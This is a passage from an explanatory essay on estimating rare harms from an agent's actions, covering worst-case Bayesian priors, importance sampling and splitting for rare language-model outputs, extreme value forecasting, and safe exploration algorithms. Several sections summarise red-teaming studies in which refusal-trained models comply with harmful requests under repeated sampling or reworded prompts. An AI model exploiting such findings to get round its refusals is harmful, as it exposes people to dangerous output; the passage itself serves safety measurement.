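With *q* = 0.8, a limit of 0.1% and 1,000 harmless trials, (1 − *u*)ⁿ is 0.368, and the confidence is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.368), or about 92%. To reach 95%, the agent needs 1,558 harmless trials. An agent with *q* = 0.5 needs 2,943, close to the frequentist figure of 2,995, and one with *q* = 0.1 needs about 5,140. With *q* = 0, the guaranteed confidence stays at zero however many harmless trials there are, because the agent has given no reason to doubt that *p* is just above the limit.

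The worst prior depends on the question. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a prior chosen to be cautious about one claim can be too optimistic about another. Command B is an example, again with *q* = 0.8. For the claim that B's harm probability is at most 1%, the worst prior puts the remaining 20% of the probability just above 1%. If the agent reuses this prior to estimate the chance of harm on the next run, it gets 0.18%. But the worst prior for the next-run estimate puts that 20% near *p* = 10% and gives 0.8%, more than four times as high.

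B's ten trials also help much more with the second question. They raise the agent's confidence in the 1% limit only from 80% to 81.6%, but they reduce the worst-case chance of harm on the next run from 20% to 0.8%. For C, that worst-case chance is still 20%.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much the shape of a full prior can affect the answer. They calculated how many failure-free uses a program needs before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will also survive the next 46. With Laplace's prior, the answer is 4,602. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of *p*, and assumed the worst case within each range. The answer rose to between 39,294 and 46,861, depending on where they drew the boundaries. The shape of Laplace's prior within those ranges,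 for which nobody had argued, had therefore reduced the number of tests required by at least 34,000.

### What this means for driverless cars

Zhao and colleagues used this method to calculate the two mileages for driverless cars in their study of road testing. In both cases the assessor wants 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The prior belief is about a more ambitious goal, a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure before testing that the design has reached this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, and one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

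Zhao and colleagues suggest that a belief as strong as 90% could rest on a simple backup system that stops the car safely and that engineers can check by conventional methods. The reduction of 206 million miles from the frequentist figure is only as trustworthy as those checks. Zhao and colleagues also show that, with this belief alone, no amount of driving can support a claim that the cars are safer than the goal.

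After one death, the strong belief becomes a disadvantage. The assessor who is 90% sure now needs 3.88 billion miles to show that the rate is below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion with Laplace's prior. This is because, in the worst case, a car that had reached the goal would be so close to perfect that a death would be extremely unlikely, so the death is strong evidence that the car never reached it.

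Zhao and colleagues (2020) also examine how far a safety record in one city can serve as evidence in another. Suppose the cars have driven 69 million miles in the first city without a death. If the assessor is certain that they are no more dangerous in the second city, they need no further miles there. An assessor who is 99% sure needs 19 million, and one who is 80% sure needs 170 million. That last figure is far more than was enough in the first city, where the assessor had a direct belief about the cars' safety rather than only a comparison with another city.

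Beyond a certain point, driving more miles in the first city increases the number needed in the second. A very long clean record in the first city favours the hypothesis that the cars are almost perfect there, and in the worst case they are almost perfect only there. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software, so it would also apply to runs of command A from before an upgrade.

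### Doubts about independence

These results all assume that trials are independent, and by Cromwell's rule an assessor shouldn't be certain of that either. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for some probability that failures cluster. In the extreme case, every trial has the same outcome as the first, so if the first trial succeeds, the record will contain no failures.

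In one example, a system has passed 100,000 tests without failure. The assessor's prior belief is that its failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000, but not that it is zero. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on that probability is 0.0047%. If the assessor gives clustering a probability of just 0.35%, the bound is 10%, about 2,100 times higher.

For such an assessor, further clean tests eventually reduce confidence. A long enough clean record is unlikely if each test has the same independent chance of failing, however small, but not under perfect clustering, where every outcome copies the first. A longer clean record is therefore stronger evidence that the tests were all easy or that nobody was detecting the failures. A few failures can then increase confidence, because a failure among many successes rules out perfect clustering.

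If the assessor thinks that harm may be impossible, confidence keeps rising, but only up to a limit. With *q* = 0.8 and a 1% belief in perfect clustering, that limit is about 98.8%. More tests of the same kind won't raise it, but other evidence can. The maintenance agent could run the command on servers that differ from one another, or plant a known fault to check that it would notice one.

### Records that don't show what went wrong

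*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies records that are accurate but lack detail. Its example is a driverless car's safety monitor, which can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. The log may show that the monitor failed, but not in which of these ways.

Ignoring the kind of failure doesn't change the conservative result while the monitor has never failed, but it can change the result greatly after one failure. Suppose the assessor believes that even an excellent monitor has a tiny probability of each kind of failure. If the first failure comes after about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor needs to see about 10 trillion more to regain 95% confidence. A calculation that ignores the kind of failure gives a number about 1,000 times smaller.

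That gap comes from their calculations for records much longer than any practical test could produce. Another of their results holds for a record of any length. If the assessor can't rule out that a monitor good enough to meet its target would never raise a false alarm, then in the worst case a single false alarm proves that this monitor has missed the target, and no later record can restore confidence. Someone who saw only "one failure" in a log would miss this and might think more testing could solve the problem.

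When the detail is missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every combination of failures that the log allows and using the lowest. The maintenance agent can avoid the problem by recording whether each harmful run lost data or only interrupted a service, because it can't recover this later from a count of harms.

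## How can harms too rare to appear in a sample be estimated?

If command A does harm once in 100,000 runs, its 300 harmless runs are just what anyone would expect, and another 10,000 would probably be harmless too. The rate still matters if the agent runs A on thousands of servers every day. The obvious way to estimate it is to run A many times in a simulator and divide the number of harms by the number of runs. With harm probability *p* and *n* independent runs, the standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is

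√((1 − *p*)/(*np*))

Estimating a harm's probability *p* with a relative error of 10% takes about 100/*p* runs. For a harm that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 runs, that is 10 million runs, which would produce about 100 harms.

Smaller samples don't give useful estimates. If the true rate of harm is 1 in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that none of 10,000 runs does harm, and the estimate is then zero. If any run does harm, the estimate is at least 1 in 10,000, which is at least ten times too high.

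Researchers have studied this problem closely in language models, which write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually pick each token at random according to probabilities they calculate. A model can therefore answer the same request harmlessly thousands of times and then harmfully. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also complied with 1.6% in the first test but with only 64% in the second, so a test with one answer per request would have rated the two models equally safe.

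### Making the harm common, then correcting for it

Suppose action A does harm only when the disk is nearly full (1 run in 1,000) while a backup is running (1 run in 100). If the two conditions are independent, they coincide in 1 run in 100,000. In a simulator, the agent can make each condition occur in half the runs, so a quarter of the runs do harm. The combination is then 25,000 times as common as in reality, so the agent counts each harmful run as 1/25,000 of a harm. With this correction, 300 simulated runs give the same 10% error as 10 million ordinary ones.

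Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Let *P*(*x*) be the true probability of an outcome *x* and *Q*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulation, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if *x* is harmful and 0 if not. After *k* simulated runs, the estimate is

(1/*k*) × the sum of *h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) over all the runs

The estimate is right on average as long as *Q* gives some probability to every harmful outcome that can happen. The ideal *Q* would produce only harmful outcomes, in their true proportions. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the harm probability, so one run would be enough, but building this *Q* requires already knowing that probability.

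Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of a less ideal *Q* into two parts. If a share *r* of the simulated runs is harmful, the squared relative error is

(1 − *r* + *D*)/(*kr*)

where *D* measures how much *Q* distorts the proportions of the different harmful outcomes. In the example, *r* is 1/4 and *D* is zero.

A large *D* is hard to notice. Suppose A also does harm when a security certificate has expired, which happens in 1 run in 100,000, and the agent leaves that rate unchanged in the simulator. The true harm probability is now about 1 in 50,000. But 99.7% of samples of 300 runs will contain no expired certificate, and their estimates will centre on half the true figure. In the remaining samples, a single run with an expired certificate can push the estimate above 1%. The method is still right on average, but an agent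 that makes only one estimate will probably see about 75 harms with equal weights and no sign of a problem. Yang and colleagues warn that the usual check, which looks for uneven weights, can't detect harmful outcomes that never appeared in the sample.

### Importance sampling with language models

Language models suit this method because anyone with access to a model's internals can calculate the exact probability of any text it might write. Angell and colleagues altered each model so that harmful answers became more common, then reweighted the results. With 1,000 answers per request, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 answers by the unaltered model. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It relies on a second model to identify harmful answers, and that model makes mistakes.

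Building the altered model also requires some examples of harmful answers, which are scarce when harm is very rare. Yang and colleagues therefore train it on a stand-in goal that is related to the harm but easier to measure, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. For example, if the harm is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the stand-in could be issuing the delete command, with or without the permissions.

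The researchers checked their estimates against events whose true probabilities they could calculate. Most of their tests measured how often a particular token appears in a short text. This is harmless, but its probability can be calculated reliably from the model's own probabilities, even for events of 1 in a billion, where plain sampling would need about 100 billion texts for a 10% error. For events between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. The estimates were still rough. When each estimate used 128 texts from GPT-2, a small model, about 95% of the estimates for events in this range were within a factor of 16 of the true probability.

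In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) study how often a model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read, without training an altered model. Their program cuts a story at a random point, lets the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours difficult text. They then combine samples made with different strengths of this preference and correct for the preference. Yang and colleagues tried this approach on their own events and found no examples of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They think such small edits rarely lead to isolated pockets of unusual text.

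### Approaching the harm in stages

Another method, called *splitting*, breaks a rare harm into a series of fairly common steps towards it. Suppose A does harm by filling the disk. The agent simulates 1,000 runs, and in 100 of them disk use passes 70%. It saves the state of the simulated server at the moment each of these runs passes 70%, then starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with fresh chance events. Of these, 100 pass 80%. The agent repeats the procedure from 80%, and 100 runs pass 88%. From there, 100 of the next 1,000 pass 95%, and 40 of the last 1,000 fill the disk. The estimated harm probability is

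0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.000004, or 4 in a million

This took 5,000 simulated runs. If the stages were independent, the relative error would be about 24%, and plain sampling would need about 4 million runs to match it. The real error is larger because runs that start from the same saved state resemble each other.

The probability of harm is the probability of reaching the first level, multiplied by the probability of reaching each later level given that the previous one was reached. In *subset simulation*, a common version, the program sets the levels as it goes so that a fixed share of runs, such as 10%, passes each one.

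In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used subset simulation to study excessively long answers and, in most of their models, endless repetition. There are natural ways to measure how close an answer comes to these behaviours, such as counting its tokens. The method needs only a model's answers, so it also worked on two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. But the researchers drew the prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary. The results varied substantially with the choice of distribution, and the researchers don't present them as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

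Many harms have no such measure. For example, an agent that has deleted nine directories of temporary files is no closer to deleting the only copy of an experiment. The ideal measure would be the probability that a run will end in harm, given what has happened so far. Yang and colleagues point out that, at the start of a run, this is the same probability the agent is trying to estimate.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters which measure is used to judge an unfinished answer's closeness to harm. Their program pauses a model while it is writing many answers in parallel and groups the unfinished answers by this measure. It copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. If it turns one answer into ten copies, each copy gets a tenth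 of the weight. The final estimate is the combined weight of the harmful answers, and they prove that it is right on average for any measure of closeness.

In their main test, a small model continued a story, and the harm was a toxic continuation. Among about a million ordinary samples, 1.24 in 100,000 were toxic. The table gives results for estimates that each used 14,336 samples. The row for plain sampling is calculated from the formula at the start of this section.

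| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation | Estimates of zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.7 | 11% |
| Splitting, random groups | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91% |
| Splitting by toxicity so far | 1.86 | 4.8 | 6% |
| Splitting by the model's internal state, then by toxicity | 1.29 | 2.0 | 3% |

Early in a story, its toxicity so far is a poor guide to where it is going, because little has happened yet. The model's internal state seems to hold earlier clues. The best version still needs about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same standard deviation, and the others need more. Their main advantage is that they rarely return an estimate of zero, except with random groups. The true rate is also uncertain, since a million samples contained only about 13 toxic stories.

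Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of widening the definition of harm after sampling. For another story, they lowered the toxicity threshold until the harm was almost seven times as common, then estimated the new rate from the old samples. Splitting by internal state and then toxicity gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate. Angell and colleagues' method gave estimates that were 58% too low, because the altered model had concentrated on the original kind of harm.

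### How to score an estimate of one in a billion

Squared error, the usual score for an estimate, works badly for tiny probabilities. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, an estimate of zero scores better than one of 3 in 100,000, though zero is the more dangerous mistake. Scores based on ratios penalize the same proportional error equally at any scale, but many become infinite when the estimate is zero.

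In an early comparison of methods, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) estimated how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular token. Importance sampling over the inputs did better than extrapolating from the model's internal values, and both did better than plain sampling. However, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, partly to remove estimates of zero. An agent facing an unknown danger couldn't do this, because it wouldn't know the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the unadjusted estimates on the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

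They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *e*, the penalty is

∫ (*t* − *p*)/(*t* + ε)^α d*t*, from *t* = *p* to *t* = *e*

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite. Multiplying the result by *p*^(α−2) makes a tenfold error count about the same at 1 in a billion as at 1 in 100,000. With α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high, but with α = 2 it gets almost five times the penalty. The scoring rule is *proper*, meaning that an honest best estimate gets the best expected score.

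Parulekar and Liu used it to test their own splitting method. Text can't change by very small amounts, so they split on the model's internal values, and measured how close the model was to producing the target token by how far that token's score fell below the highest score. With α = 1.5, splitting beat the extrapolation method on two of three small models and roughly tied on the third. With α = 2, extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating the risk of a catastrophe may be useful, unless it drives the agent towards another danger, such as leaving a faulty server alone. Parulekar and Liu don't present their own estimates as safety guarantees, because the estimates rely on a fitted approximation of the model's internal values, and some of the sampled values may not correspond to any real input.

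### Extending the tail

An agent without a simulator can still use near misses from real runs. Suppose disk use passed 70% in 30 of A's 300 runs and 80% in three of them, a tenfold drop. If the rate keeps falling tenfold with every ten points, 1 run in 1,000 will pass 90% and 1 in 10,000 will fill the disk. This estimate is far below the 1% upper bound the agent gets from knowing only that all 300 runs were harmless.

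*Extreme value theory* studies when such extrapolation is justified. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the *Gumbel* type, the share *S*(*x*) of cases above a high value *x* approximately satisfies

ln *S*(*x*) = *ax* + *b*

so the agent can fit a straight line to the highest observations and extend it.

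The result is very sensitive to those few observations. Three runs out of 300 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, and repeating the calculation with these two rates puts the chance of a full disk at about 1 in a million and 1 in 400. The tail may also change shape. In the splitting example, disk use passed 70% and 80% as often as here, but the simulated risk of a full disk was 4 in a million, 25 times lower than this extrapolation. The risk on a real server could also be higher than the line predicts, for instance if a clean-up program stops working when the disk is 85% full.

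In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to estimate how the risk from the worst query grows with the number of queries a model receives. They measured the probability *p* that a query produces a harmful answer, which is informative even when no harmful answer has appeared. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest values of *x* = −ln(−ln *p*). Suppose the worst query in 10 has a probability of 10⁻⁸, the worst in 100 has 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻². The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the worst in 10,000 should have a probability of 10% and the worst in 100,000 about 32%.

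They tested four Claude models with generated queries about 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the values of *x* were too low 72% of the time, so the ordinary queries predicted the worst ones poorly. To save computation, most tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text. In a smaller test with repeated real answers, the method correctly predicted in three-quarters of cases whether the worst query would have a probability above 50%.

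These forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, but users trying to cause harm have every reason to send different ones. Rewording a request can greatly change the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would comply rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

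They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest harm probability among the rest. If a share *F* of queries has a harm probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries reaches the threshold is 1 − *F*ⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but because the split was random, almost all the remaining queries were new wordings of requests already in the first group. The test therefore provides little evidence about requests on new subjects.

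### Failures the simulator leaves out

Importance sampling and splitting estimate how often harm occurs in the simulator. If the simulator doesn't include certificates, no simulated run can fail because a certificate expired. Changing the simulation's probabilities doesn't help, because the reweighting uses the simulator's own value of *P*, which is zero for that failure. More runs reduce the estimate's random error but don't account for the missing failure.

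In most of the language-model studies, the model is its own simulator, so the simulator can produce any text the model could write. But the results cover only what the model writes, not the effects of that text. The maintenance agent could use these methods to estimate how often it would choose to run command C, but it needs a simulator of the server to estimate how often C destroys data.

Suppose the agent has a simulator, which puts the probability of harm at 1 in 100,000 for each of the three commands. For each command, the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out some kind of failure, and it doesn't know how often that failure would occur. The worst-case Bayesian method from the previous section gives the most this doubt can add to the chance of harm on the next run. For A, with 300 harmless real runs, it adds at most about 1 in 80,000, roughly as much as the simulated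 risk. For B, with ten, it can add 1 in 2,800. For C, with none, it can add the full 1%, which is a thousand times the simulated risk, and a longer simulation would not reduce it.

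## What can be concluded about an action that has never been tried?

Suppose the maintenance agent has two untried commands, C and D. One repairs the server completely and the other wipes it, and nothing in the agent's records or the commands themselves indicates which is which. Liaw and Plaut (2026) call this the "Heaven or Hell problem" in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In their version, one action has unlimited benefits and the other does unlimited harm.

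No method can do better than guess here. The agent's records cover only A and B, so they would be the same whether C or D was the disastrous command. Any method that chooses from those records therefore has the same probability *q* of picking C in both cases. The agent wipes the server with probability *q* if C is disastrous and 1 − *q* if D is, and one of these is at least one half. Another thousand runs of A would not change this, and a prior that favours C would reduce the risk in one case by as much as it raised it in the other. Running C once would settle the question, but half the time it would also wipe the server. The agent could run neither command, but then it would give up the repair and learn nothing.

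Any conclusion about C therefore needs an assumption that links C to something the agent already knows. Liaw and Plaut sort earlier research on safe exploration by the assumption it makes. Some researchers give the agent the safety rules in advance or let it ask a mentor, while others assume that a single mistake can do only limited damage. An agent with only its own records usually has to assume that similar actions are about equally dangerous.

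### Similar actions

Suppose the commands delete log files above a certain age. Command A deletes logs older than 30 days, and B deletes those older than 10 days. If the harm probability changes by at most *L* for each day's difference, the agent can extend A's upper bound to C:

bound for C = bound for A + *L* × distance between A and C

Mathematicians call a function with this property *Lipschitz continuous*. Suppose *L* is half a percentage point per day. Since A's bound is 0.99%, C's bound is 2% if it deletes logs older than 28 days, and 13.5% if it deletes logs older than 5 days. B is closer to the 5-day version of C, but B's own bound is 26%, so its record can't lower C's bound. If *L* were two points per day, the bound for the 5-day version would be 51% from A's record and 36% from B's, so ten trials of a similar command would give a lower bound than 300 trials of a less similar one.

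Suppose a weekly report needs the last seven days of logs. Deleting logs older than seven days does no harm, but deleting logs older than five days always ruins the report. The bound of 13.5% is then badly wrong, and nothing in the 310 harmless runs indicated this. The danger jumps from 0 to 100% between the seven-day and six-day commands, so the correct *L* is 100 percentage points per day. With that value, A's record gives no useful bound even for a command that deletes logs older than 29 days, because a single *L* has to cover the steepest change anywhere, including places far from the action in question.

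Trials can show that an assumed *L* is too small, but not that it is large enough, because the steepest change may lie among untried actions. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) adds that estimating *L* from trials requires trials already known to be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving *L* from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. That works better for machines than for software. A motor has limited force, so engineers can say how much a small change in its settings could matter. There is no such limit on what a small change to a software command could do.

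The agent also needs a measure of distance under which nearby actions are similarly dangerous. Textual similarity can be misleading. The command `rm -r data/tmp` deletes a temporary folder, but with one more space, `rm -r data /tmp` deletes the whole data folder. Plaut and colleagues prove their results for an agent that knows neither *L* nor which description of its situation makes similar cases similarly dangerous, but their agent can ask a mentor.

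Even a correct *L* helps little when conditions are far from familiar. Liaw and Plaut consider an agent that can act or abstain, where abstaining is worth 0 and acting in familiar conditions is worth 1. At a distance *T* from those conditions, acting could still be worth 1, or only 1 − *LT*. Suppose the agent faces *T* rounds, all at that distance. If it acts even once, it risks losing *LT* − 1, and if it never acts, it risks missing a total gain of *T*. Either way, its average loss per round need not shrink as *T* grows.

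### Expanding a safe set step by step

The agent can work outwards from its starting point in small steps. It runs a nearby action that its assumption shows to be safe, then uses the result to judge actions slightly further away. The best-known algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). They call the task "hopeless" without assumptions, and require at least one action known to be safe at the start.

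SafeOpt also needs a measurement of how close each trial came to harm. Suppose the agent is choosing how many jobs to run at once on a server that crashes if free memory falls below 1 GB. Engineers know that each job takes at most 0.5 GB. The agent starts with four jobs, which it knows to be safe, and finds 5 GB free. This is 4 GB above the limit, so it can safely add eight jobs. With 12 jobs it finds 3 GB free, because each job takes only 0.25 GB. It can then go to 16 jobs, which leave 2 GB, then to 18, which leave 1.5 GB, and then to 19, which leave 1.25 GB. The agent stops there because it can't rule out that one more job would take 0.5 GB and crash the server, although 20 jobs would in fact have been safe.

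Sui and colleagues show that, under the same assumption, no algorithm with the same measurement accuracy can establish that an action outside the *reachable set* is safe. They therefore compare SafeOpt with the best action inside that set rather than the best overall. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) has the same restriction.

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. After each trial, it gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting, tried or not. SafeOpt counts a new setting *x*′ as safe if some setting *x* that it already counts as safe satisfies

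ℓ(*x*) − *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*

Here ℓ(*x*) is the bottom of the estimated range for *x*, *d* is the distance between the settings and *h* is the safety limit. SafeOpt considers the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, and tries the one whose value is most uncertain. A simpler version, which always tried the safe setting with the highest possible value, sometimes got stuck because it skipped unpromising settings at the edge of the safe set.

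One test of SafeOpt used data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, covering 126 electrode arrangements. A response that was too weak counted as unsafe, because bad arrangements hinder recovery and are often painful. An algorithm with no safety rule soon chose an unsafe arrangement, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

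Suppose the eleventh job makes the server start a second copy of its database, which takes 4 GB. The agent's first step, from four jobs to 12, then crashes the server. The agent calculated correctly from a wrong limit of 0.5 GB per job.

SafeOpt relies on a second smoothness assumption. To calculate the margins of error, it needs an upper limit on the function's *RKHS norm*, a number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive this limit from what engineers usually know about a machine. Every implementation they knew of set the margins by a rule of thumb instead, such as two standard deviations.

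To see how much this matters, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function. With the rule of thumb, 2,862 runs tried something unsafe. With the correct norm, none did. When they entered a norm of 2.5 instead of 10, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although the algorithm was configured to allow for only 1%. Entering a very high norm as a precaution can make the margins so wide that the algorithm never finds another safe setting to try.

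Their alternative, LoSBO, leaves the norm out of the safety rule. It takes the latest measurement, subtracts the largest possible measurement error and *L* times the distance to the new setting, and allows that setting only if the result is still above the limit. If *L* and the maximum error are correct, LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting. The Gaussian process only chooses among settings that pass this test, so a poor model can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. LoSBO still depends on *L*, and Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that it explores well. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends the method to several safety limits at once.

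Other successors try to learn how smooth the function is. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data and deliberately overestimates it. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) generate many random functions that fit the data so far. At each setting, they use the highest and lowest values of these functions as bounds. The functions can include sudden jumps, which most earlier methods handle badly. In 20 trials on a real pendulum attached to a rotating arm, the method found much better control settings without breaking a safety limit.

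The guarantee assumes that the true function is like another random draw from the same collection. This assumption replaces the smoothness limit with a prior, which can also be wrong. If hardly any of the random functions have a large enough jump at the eleventh job, the agent will still crash the server.

### Safe regions that don't connect

Suppose instead that running 21 to 40 jobs crashes the server, but that with more than 40 the server switches to storing data on disk and needs little memory. An agent that starts with four jobs will never discover that more than 40 is safe, because the dangerous settings are closer to its known settings. Any margin large enough to allow 41 jobs would also allow 30.

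The same thing happens when actions change the state of the world. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study a safe zone of states and actions from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. They prove that data from inside a zone can help enlarge it only by ruling out some possibilities outside it, which requires some form of continuity. Their algorithm alternates between enlarging the zone and improving its model of the world until neither changes. In simulated control tasks, it did this without breaking a safety limit. But they expect exploration to stay within the connected region where it began, so the agent has to start in another region to explore it. In the example, someone who knows about the disk mode would have to tell the agent that 50 jobs are safe.

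*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) takes a riskier approach than SafeOpt. It treats a setting as safe if the top of its estimated range is above the limit, whereas SafeOpt requires the bottom to be above it. This lets the search jump between regions, but it will sometimes try unsafe settings. The method limits the total size of these violations. That may be acceptable when the damage is easy to repair, but not when a single violation could be catastrophic.

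### Shared features and mechanisms

Actions that look different may still have something in common that affects how dangerous they are. Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on film recommendations, using ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. They used some of these people's ratings to calculate 20 numerical features for each film. A new person's ratings then showed how much that person liked each feature, which helped to predict their ratings of other films. A recommendation counted as unsafe if the person had rated the film below the overall average.

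One person had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating. Starting from that film, SafeOpt suggested *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the person had rated above the limit. An algorithm without a safety rule made *So I Married an Axe Murderer* its fourth suggestion, and the person had rated that film below the limit. A maintenance agent could similarly use records from other servers to learn which features of commands are associated with harm.

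If the agent knows how commands cause harm, it can combine their records more exactly. Suppose A restarts a database, B clears its cache, and C does A and then B. If C can do harm only through these two steps, and each is as dangerous within C as on its own, then C's harm probability is at most the sum of A's and B's. To be 95% confident that both bounds hold, the agent can use a 97.5% bound for each. These are 1.2% for A and 30.8% for B, so C's bound is 32%. Nearly all of this comes from B's short record, so the agent can lower C's bound by running B more often, without running C. The assumption fails if the steps interact, for example if clearing the cache corrupts data while the database is still restarting.

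An agent can also estimate the risk of a harm it has never caused. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023), an agent recognises nearby unsafe states and learns how often each action leads from one state to another. Suppose copying a file leaves the disk nearly full 10% of the time, and the safest command from there fills it 20% of the time. If the other outcomes are harmless, the risk over the two steps is 2%, which the agent can calculate without having filled a disk. But the agent keeps separate counts for each action in each state, so for an untried action, the probabilities of the first step come entirely from its prior. The method therefore helps only to estimate the risk of what happens afterwards.

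Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, consider what a different action would have done on the same occasion. Their example is a trial of a new blood-pressure drug that must not do much worse than the standard one. When a patient takes the new drug, nobody observes what the standard one would have done. Avery and colleagues predict this from earlier patients who took the standard drug, then add a margin large enough to cover, say, 99% of the prediction errors in a separate group. If the earlier patients were younger than those in the trial, they give more weight to the older ones among them.

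This method limits how often the new drug does unacceptably worse than the standard one, but doesn't protect each individual patient. It also works only if some earlier patients resemble the new ones. If the first hospital treated nobody over 80, we can't learn how the standard drug works at that age by reweighting the hospital's records.

### Conditions that were always present

An agent may know that a command works but not when it is safe to use. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) addresses this problem for *planners*, programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A planner describes the world as a list of facts. Each action has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold for it to work, and *effects*, the facts it changes. In the paper, the planner doesn't know the preconditions and has only records of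 successful runs.

Stern and Juba treat every fact that held before all the successful runs of an action as a precondition. These facts must include all the real preconditions, since the action would otherwise have failed at least once, but they may also include irrelevant ones. In their example, a delivery truck has driven to a destination only once, when the package was already there. The planner therefore requires the package to be there before every such drive. A successful drive with the package elsewhere removes this requirement.

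Suppose all ten runs of B took place on a Tuesday, with a recent backup and a disk less than half full. The planner then allows B only when all three conditions hold. It can't discover by itself that the day is irrelevant, because it will run B only on Tuesdays. Someone else has to run B on another day and add the result to the records.

When the conditions hold, the planner treats B as certain to work, whereas the statistical upper bound on B's probability of causing harm is 26%. This certainty comes from assuming that chance plays no part, that the records include every relevant fact, and that the preconditions are a simple list of facts that must all hold. Suppose B is harmless as long as at least one of two database copies is running. If only the first copy was running in five of the runs and only the second in the other five, neither copy was running in all ten, so the planner will require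 neither and may run B when both are down.

More records make the planner more useful, but they aren't needed for safety. Stern and Juba calculate how many are enough for it to solve most problems. With ten actions and 20 yes-or-no facts, about 7,900 recorded plans are enough for 95% confidence that the planner will solve at least 95% of new problems of the same kind. The recorded plans must include the actions that the new problems require. Command C appears in none of the agent's records, so the planner leaves it out of its model and never runs it, whatever the state of the server.

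## Why do exploring algorithms favour the actions they know least about?

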